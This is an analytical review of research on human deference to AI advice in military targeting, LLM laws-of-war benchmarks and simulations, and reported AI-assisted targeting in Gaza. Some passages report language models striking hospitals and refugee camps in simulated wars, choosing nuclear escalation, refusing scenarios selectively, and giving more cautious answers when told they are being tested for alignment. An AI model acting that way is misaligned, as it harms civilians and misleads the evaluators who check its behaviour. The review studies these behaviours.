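The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. That response is sensible if descriptions are honest, but in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, so following them more often could not improve the cadets' answers.

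Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates and do not explain the difference. The text says cadets switched in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%, but the summary tables give 14% and 23%. The higher figures are more likely to be the plain switching rates, because they exclude the rounds without advice and because 23% matches the result for all 9,000 people in 2022. The lower figures are about half as large in both groups, so they may include only some of the switches. The cadets probably did respond to the description, but their rates of 8.5% and 4.6% may not be the true shares of rounds in which they changed their minds.

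### How often they followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

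The percentages for following wrong advice are too low, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

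The real gap may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were right more often. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, should have had right advice, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. But a cadet who answered "friendly", was told "friendly" and kept that answer has not rejected the advice. If the cadets did as well as in practice, their first answer was wrong in only about 59 of the 258 rounds, so at most about 59 could be real rejections. They probably made more mistakes under time pressure, but almost certainly not enough to explain 229 rejections.

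Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were both more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and that the two groups were equally averse. The data support neither conclusion unless the researchers separate people who rejected the advice from people who already agreed with it.

That distinction matters because rejecting right advice can also kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

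### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, although Defense One (2026) reported the study as good news that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. The cadets were not randomly assigned to training, and the two groups differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. The cadets also took part three years later, when many more people had used chatbots, and as future officers they may have tried harder at a military task.

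The cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the 9,000 people in 2022. They were also more doubtful that AI is more accurate than humans.

But neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it seems to explain the gap. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both, along with practice scores, age and sex, the odds that a cadet followed wrong AI advice were still 61% lower than for a member of the public (95% confidence interval 19% to 81% lower). People with a stronger AI background were not detectably better at resisting wrong advice.

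The cause could still be general military training in making decisions, or the traits West Point looks for when it admits students. The academy could test this by giving half of a new class its AI training before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

### Trainee officers behind a gun

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the Australian simulations mentioned earlier, which tested AI labels on a video screen. The researchers recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner who used a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

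The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. In one series, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video, and the labels could be right or wrong. The correct decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon and hold fire otherwise.

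The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. The labels seemed to make no difference, so the researchers blurred the footage for another 27 trainees, in case the first group had seen too well.

| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The researchers attribute these figures to the first series of clips, but they average out to the totals for both series.)

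The labels had no statistically significant effect in either series, with clear or blurred footage, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large one. The researchers' statistical model gives a coefficient and a standard error for the labels. Because they coded a wrong label as −1 and a right one as 1, changing from wrong to right has twice the effect of the coefficient. For the first series in clear footage, the coefficient is 0.00 and the standard error is 0.21, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in log odds is:

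2 × 0.00 ± 1.96 × 2 × 0.21 = −0.82 to 0.82

As multiples of the odds of a correct decision, this runs from 0.44 to 2.3. The same calculation for all four sets of clips gives these results:

| Clips | Best estimate of how a right label multiplied the odds, compared with a wrong one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 1.0 | 0.44 to 2.3 |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 1.3 | 0.41 to 4.3 |
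| Gun or phone, clear | 2.4 | 0.52 to 11 |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 0.58 | 0.12 to 2.8 |

Even on the narrowest of these intervals, a trainee who decides correctly 75% of the time when the label is wrong might therefore decide correctly between 57% and 87% of the time when it is right. An army deciding whether to buy the software would want to know where in that range the true figure falls.

### Who they shot by mistake

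The trainees did need help. In the model for clear footage, when the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, they decided correctly 94% of the time if the person had a rifle but only 32% of the time if the person had a camera. They shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time, probably because of the camera's unusual shape. Given the confidence interval, a right label could have changed that 32% to anything from 17% to 52%.

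Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees were hesitant to shoot. They report that, in clear footage, trainees were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. This is hard to reconcile with the results for people with cameras. The figures make more sense if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of shots were correct. Given the overall accuracy of 77.6%, the trainees would then have shot the unarmed person in about 41% of the clips that showed one and failed to shoot the armed person in about 3%, so their main error would have been shooting too often.

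The trainees had good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that they had told the trainees the labels could be wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. They were right to, since about half the labels were wrong, but with a system that made one mistake in 50, the same habit would lead them to ignore labels that were nearly always correct.

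Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people favour what they can see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar tool. The trainees' own accounts give this some support. When the footage was clear and the label was right, trainees reported in 51.8% of responses that the label had no effect. They reported this less often when the footage was blurred, and in 45.2% of responses to wrong labels on blurred footage they reported that the label had affected their decision negatively. Their actual decisions showed no clear sign of this, although with only 27 people it would have been easy to miss.

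### A robot that guessed

An earlier study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. They showed participants pictures of drone strikes and of children who might die, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

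In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they fired a missile or withdrew. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, but it disagreed with them in half the rounds whether or not they were right.

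| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

By the earlier formula, a robot that guesses would be right in about 28% of its disagreements with the students, so they should have kept their first answers. Following the robot lowered their accuracy by about 18 percentage points when it disagreed. Because they almost always kept their answers when it agreed, their accuracy across all rounds fell by about half as much.

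The robot's appearance hardly mattered. The students followed a life-sized robot in the room about as often as one on a screen. Online, participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked, and in 65.1% with a machine that gave its opinions in a text box. Their opinion of its ability mattered more. The online participants rated the robot's skill at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who rated it higher relative to themselves changed their answers more often. Following the robot would have been reasonable if it had been as good as they thought, but they were wrong to believe in its skill without having seen any evidence of it.

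Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their experiments can't show that people defer to AI in particular. Unsure participants might have followed a stranger's advice just as readily. The results are therefore compatible with those of Shandler and colleagues, whose military participants trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts.

More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so it was harder for the robot to persuade them to kill than to spare.

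### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from counting differently. Holbrook and colleagues give the share of disagreements in which people gave way, while Kahn and colleagues give shares of all rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed. Advice that is right half the time will contradict people's first answers about half the time. If people rarely switch when the adviser agrees, the 14% and 23% in Kahn and colleagues' tables become roughly 28% and 46% of disagreements. The four groups can then be compared:

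| Group | Gave way when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|
| West Point cadets | About 28% |
| Public of similar age and education | About 46% |
| Students with the robot | 58% |
| Online adults with the robot | 67% |

A real difference remains, but the experiments differed in so many ways at once that nobody can say how much each possible cause contributed.

The experiments differ most obviously in what people could see. The Australian trainees were looking at the person they might shoot, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had already disappeared. They were unsure of their first answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. Among the students, initial confidence averaged 66 for those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed and 49 for those who changed it.

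However, people who can see the evidence can still follow wrong advice if the evidence is hard to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, even though they could see the whole image. An analyst looking at grainy drone footage of a figure on a roof may be more like these radiologists than like a trainee watching a man raise a rifle.

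Warnings about reliability probably explain less than Dobos and colleagues suggest, since Holbrook's robot also said it could be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a more direct test, in which people sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On images where the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one. People who worked without AI made errors 4% of the time. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase of the experiment, when the error rates on images of this kind were 24% without a warning and 15% with one.

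Seeing the AI make a mistake may make people more wary of its advice than any warning would. The Australian trainees could catch a wrong label, and many then stopped trusting the other labels. Holbrook's participants never learned whether the robot had been right. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the AI before it began to make errors. A targeting system that is right most of the time would build trust in much the same way. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore reduce the number of wrong recommendations while making officers less likely to catch those that remain.

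The effect of time pressure is unclear. The Australian trainees had about 20 seconds per clip, and some complained that there was no urgency. The cadets had ten seconds at most, yet mostly kept their answers. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to decide but saw each photograph for less than a second. Time to examine the evidence may matter more than time to think about the answer. In the 2022 survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds with AI advice, but those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

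Fatigue from long shifts could matter too. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of underwater threat detection, people relied on an automatic aid to a reasonable degree even when tired. But the aid did not improve their detection when they were alert, and fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms.

The effects of training and experience are also hard to isolate. The cadets and the public had the same view of the aircraft, but they differed in more than their training, and the Australian experiment had no civilian group to compare with the trainee officers. Medical studies suggest that experience helps but does not fully protect people from wrong advice. In Dratsch's experiment, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback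 on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in the whole sample and by 9.6 points among students. The cadets and trainee officers were also students, and none of these experiments tested officers whose job is to approve strikes.

These results may also be too optimistic because the cadets and Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they got any advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's advice as one way to reduce overtrust. The commander deciding about the rocket officer sees the name, the location and the recommendation together, and may never form an independent view.

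People may also treat an AI's moral advice differently from its identification of targets. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. One called it "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". An officer with that attitude might refuse to let software decide how many deaths are acceptable, but still accept its identification of the man on the third floor as the rocket officer.

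## What AI models recommend when asked to weigh civilian harm

In the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the advice in advance. In practice, its quality depends on the software that produces it, which increasingly includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in the US war with Iran. They add that the leading AI companies' standard safety tests do not cover military decision support or international law. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models.

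### Reciting the rule

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military rules. The questions came from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps course on rules of engagement and an ethics regulation. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for the highest.

One question describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The model must choose between three statements:

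- The attack is prohibited because any civilian casualties are unacceptable.
- The attack may go ahead only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions.
- The attack is permitted without restriction.

The middle answer is correct, but it only restates the proportionality rule. It would still be correct if the question involved 1,500 casualties instead of 15, or if the target were a single truck. A model can therefore get full marks without showing that it can judge whether 15 casualties are too many for this target.

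Johns and colleagues found that models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at applying proportionality under uncertainty. They caution that a high score shows competence on structured questions, not readiness for autonomous use. Models show a similar weakness in human rights law, which has its own proportionality test. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that the models' analysis of proportionality was often shallow and missed the court's practical balancing.

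### A simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models choose targets in 90 simulations of an air war between fictional countries, 30 each with LLaMA 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, not counting messages. Half the actions were peaceful or stopped short of violence. The other half were strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

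Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and gave each type of target a casualty value. For each model, he calculated the average casualty value per strike and the average for the deadliest strike in each simulation.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | About 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
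| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once. Its deadliest strikes also had significantly higher casualty values than GPT-4o's. The differences between the models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance.

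Each simulation has up to 252 actions, since six countries can each take three actions on each of 14 turns. A player choosing at random would have made about 40 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA mostly avoided them. But deliberately attacking a hospital or refugee camp is unlawful whatever the military advantage, so these strikes break a simpler rule than proportionality. GPT-4o made at least one such strike in about a third of its simulations, although it tied for the best score in *ARMOR 2025*. The role it was playing may have contributed, since one of the countries was an aggressor willing to escalate and accept international backlash.

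The casualty values are weaker evidence of how the models weighed harm. Drinkall based each value on three of the deadliest comparable events from 2015 to 2024. For hospitals, these killed 60, 100 and 471 people, an average of 210 but a median of 100. LLaMA chose types of target that had been deadlier in the past, but it never saw an estimate of 37 deaths, because the list of actions contained no casualty figures.

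All three models chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Across the models, the share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. That would be worrying in a system that advises a commander throughout a campaign. However, each model was responding to five copies of itself, which may have made the escalation worse.

Drinkall also changed one sentence to set the war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The location made no detectable difference to civilian strikes. But Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea (95% confidence interval 25% to 165%), which suggests that models can be sensitive to framing too.

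### Tests of 2026 models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models recommended a course of action, and three AI judges checked it against lists of legal requirements written by military law experts.

| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
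| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% | 0.7% to 1.5% |

The gap between the large and small models is far too wide to be due to chance, but the ranking of the top models is less certain. If each scenario a model answered counted once, the margin of error for the gap between Claude and GPT would be about 7.6 percentage points, more than twice the gap itself.

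Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of all violations. The leading models sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several objectives. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

A compliance score of 92% means that Claude's recommendations usually satisfied the checklists. For proportionality, the experts had decided in advance how to compare harm with advantage. Other experts might have written a different list, since academics and officers disagreed widely about the headquarters and the air base. On a sample of 27 scenarios, AI judges agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average when they had a checklist, and the same models agreed 71% of the time without one. A model may therefore be less reliable at making its own legal judgments than its score as a judge with a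 checklist suggests.

Refusing to answer was a poor sign of legal caution. The three closed-source commercial models all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the scenarios from the former Soviet Union, which Li and colleagues considered equally violent.

The same model can also give different advice depending on how people set it up. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware had a much larger effect. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Li and colleagues compressed only small models, so larger ones might lose less, but an army should test the version it will use.

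Models also handled conflicting intelligence poorly. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with contradictory reports, Claude's score for tactical decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. In the evacuated apartment block, phone data might suggest that 12 people remain while a resident says there are 29. If a model used 12 without mentioning the other figure, the commander would not see the disagreement that should prompt a check.

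Telling a model that it is being tested may also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war. He described each of five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, as either low or high. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

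Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025), an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, also found that the chance of victory and domestic support mattered most. With the added sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 models. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

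Deciding whether to start a war is very different from judging one attack, and "high" civilian casualties could refer to almost any number. Even so, if an army tells a model it is being tested, the model may give more cautious advice than it will later give commanders.

### Writing the judgment as a formula

Nobody can look inside a language model and read off how many deaths it considers acceptable for a given target. Some researchers have instead tried to write the judgment out explicitly. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a targeting system built from separate modules. It would work roughly as follows:

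1. List the possible attacks, after checking that the targets are military.
2. Predict the results of each attack and how likely they are.
3. Score those results for military advantage and civilian harm.
4. Remove attacks that fail any of the legal tests, including the duty to minimise harm and the proportionality rule.
5. Rank the remaining attacks by military advantage.

An attack passes the proportionality test if:

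civilian harm ÷ military advantage ≤ *p*

The law provides no value for *p*, so the designers have to choose one. Unlike a casualty threshold, *p* allows more deaths when the target is more valuable. The answers from the earlier experiment with academics and officers imply different values of *p*, which can change whether the system classifies an attack as legal. If striking the enemy headquarters has a military advantage of 100 and each expected death counts as 1, the academics' median maximum of 125 deaths implies a *p* of 1.25, and the officers' median of 50 implies 0.5. An attack expected to kill 80 civilians has a ratio of 0.8, so the system would classify it as legal with the academics' value and illegal with the officers'. The middle half of the academics' answers implies values of *p* from 0.5 to 5.

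People also choose the scores for harm and advantage. In this design, they assign numbers to possible results, and the software learns to predict the numbers for new ones. If killing the rocket officer scores 10 and six civilians would die, the ratio is 0.6, and the strike fails when *p* is 0.5. If they score it 12 instead, the same strike passes. Dividing harm by advantage also assumes that twice the advantage always justifies twice the deaths, which the treaty does not require.

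Kwik and colleagues describe the design as exploratory and accept that human commanders don't put numbers on either side of the comparison. The design's main strength is that *p* is written down, so a lawyer can find it and object to it, which is much harder to do with a language model.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a human planner and an AI agent assessing proportionality together. Their example is a cyberattack that would disable air defences in a coastal city for an hour but could cut hospital data links. The simulation tracks changes in the planner's trust in the AI, their shared understanding of the situation and the AI's authority over a one-hour planning period.

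The researchers chose the starting values and the weights. They set trust at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty about the environment at 0.35. The AI's authority then changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, this gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority. Maathuis and Cools say that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with these weights authority would rise at first even if uncertainty were 1, presumably the maximum, and would fall only after trust had collapsed.

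The proportionality score was positive for 44% of the planning period, or about 26 minutes. The researchers treat this as a failure that requires the team to delay, abandon or redesign the attack. But the score depends partly on the questionable assumption that military advantage falls when the AI loses authority. Disabling the air defences is worth the same to the war effort whether a person or an AI does most of the planning. More AI authority might make the attack more likely to succeed, but that would need evidence. Maathuis and Cools consider their model effective because it behaves as military doctrine would suggest, but they don't compare it with real planners' decisions.

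### How the choice of model affects the commander

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The models he tested are old, but the *WARBENCH* results support this conclusion for newer ones. Models also differed in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it only through simulated accidents, and Claude never did.

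A single model may not apply a stable standard either. Someone who prefers target A to target B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this test to choices between military targets whose collateral damage violates different moral principles, such as fairness or care for others' feelings. Most of the models' choices were too inconsistent to show that they were ranking those principles.

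The commander still makes the decision, but the recommendation gives them a starting point. Suppose half of a group of officers would approve a strike without advice. One model recommends the strike and another recommends against it, based on the same facts. If 28% of officers give way when the model disagrees with them, roughly the rate estimated for the West Point cadets, approval would be:

- With the model that favours the strike: 50% + (0.28 × 50%) = 64%
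- With the model that opposes it: 50% − (0.28 × 50%) = 36%

The gap is 28 percentage points, the same as the share of officers who give way. It would be the same whatever number approved at the start, as long as officers gave way equally often in both directions. The 28% is only a stand-in because it comes from cadets who were identifying aircraft, not judging how many deaths are acceptable.

An army could measure this difference between models before buying one. It could describe a single target, raise the expected civilian deaths step by step, and record where each model stops recommending the strike. If one model stops at 10 deaths and another at 40, their advice will conflict when the estimate falls between those numbers. Repeating the test with more valuable targets would show whether the limits rise with the military advantage, and changing only the wording would show how much the limits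 depend on it.

None of the benchmarks described here measures these limits. A commander who knows that the model usually stops recommending strikes at 40 civilian deaths can at least ask whether 40 is too many for this target. Shoker and Dorsey argue that armies need to test the whole system, including the data, the screen, the officers and the pace of operations, so a benchmark of the model alone would not be enough. Whether the law allows commanders to rely on a model's recommendation at all is a separate question.

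## Reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of officers acting on AI recommendations in wartime come from Israel's campaign in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to examine the software or its records, so the evidence consists of anonymous testimony, journalism, official statements and casualty counts.

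+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six testimonies, which the journalist Yuval Abraham shared with the paper, so the two articles don't corroborate each other. Abraham later co-directed *NAZA* (2026), a documentary named after the Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage, in which 24 military insiders describe the bombing. According to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), an Israeli television journalist doubted that such testimony could be verified, and Abraham answered that the film-makers had checked the witnesses' identities and the cases they described.

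Two other investigations drew on interviews with more people. Kingsley (2024) reports in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that he and his New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The same is true of the military's own claims about those systems.

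### What Lavender and the Gospel produce

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972's sources, it learns the characteristics of known members and searches the rest of the population for people with similar ones. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a score, as can changing phones or addresses often. Many civilians change both often in a war that has displaced most of the population. Officers choose a cutoff score, and anyone above it becomes a potential target.

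The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. It combines the results of hundreds of algorithms to suggest the locations of tunnels, rockets and other targets, according to the Post. An analyst vets each suggestion before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank". A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works.

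These tools mainly help with identifying and locating targets. Other software estimated how many civilians were nearby.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes Lavender differently. In a reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool for finding new terrorists and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

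### 37,000 names and a 10% error rate

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military denied that any such kill list existed. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names and found an error rate of about 10%. The officers said that after this check they could act on Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

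If the sample had 300 names, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/300) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

On a list of 37,000, that would mean about 2,400 to 5,000 people were wrongly marked. The true number could be well outside this range, because sampling error is probably the smallest problem with the figure.

The error rate depends on the cutoff score. One officer said the number of names changed all the time, and a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. If staff checked a shorter, stricter list, the error rate for all 37,000 would probably be higher. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000, according to The Guardian. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, more than the whole wing, although the list also covered Islamic Jihad.

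The checkers also needed a definition of a militant. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

Even a perfect list of targets would not prevent strikes on the wrong person, because the military located people through their phones. An officer said that Lavender's most common mistakes came from targets who had given their phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The sample reportedly measured whether the named person belonged to Hamas, not whether he was carrying the phone.

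### How carefully officers checked

The account of 20-second reviews comes from one officer, who said he spent about that long on each name, handled dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice, because the armed groups were thought to have no women in their military wings. This check would catch some errors, but any civilian man would pass it. The strike still needed a separate check of the expected collateral damage, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole approval.

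Other accounts vary widely. According to the NZ Herald, vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military reduced this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. Kingsley also found that units differed. Some officers confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough.

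The IDF says its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. It told the Times that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. +972's officers said that permission to skip the independent check came from their superiors, which directly contradicts the military's account and goes beyond a gap between its written rules and what some units did. The Times confirmed the orders on casualty limits with officers who knew their contents, but the claim that the army approved Lavender's lists wholesale rests on testimony.

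The Post's reporting suggests that officers may not always have known when they were deferring to a machine. Senior commanders could not tell which findings came from AI. Analysts could click on a finding to see the data behind it, but one former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew which findings came from AI.

Some intelligence officers had worried about the software for years. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. A commander who knew that a finding came from one of these tools could have asked an Arabic speaker to check it.

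### Civilian deaths approved in advance

Two of the six officers said that, early in the war, they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. The army reportedly approved more than 100 civilian deaths per strike on some senior commanders. One officer recalled separate limits for strikes on brigade and battalion commanders.

The Times obtained a more precise history of the limits:

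| Date | Reported limit on civilians at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October 2023 | Up to 500 a day across all strikes, a limit the military removed two days later |
| 5 November 2023 | Special permission needed above ten for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
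| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes above ten, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

One officer who spoke to +972 said that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again, but the Times reports no such drop. Different units may have had different limits, or the officer may have misremembered.

*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the military now acknowledges using numerical thresholds. The military says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. The American cutoff worked the same way on paper. Accounts differ on what officers did when the estimate fell below the threshold. One officer told +972 that they could accept 20 civilian deaths for any fighter without special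 permission, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". If he is right, officers in his unit used the threshold to decide whether the expected harm was legally acceptable.

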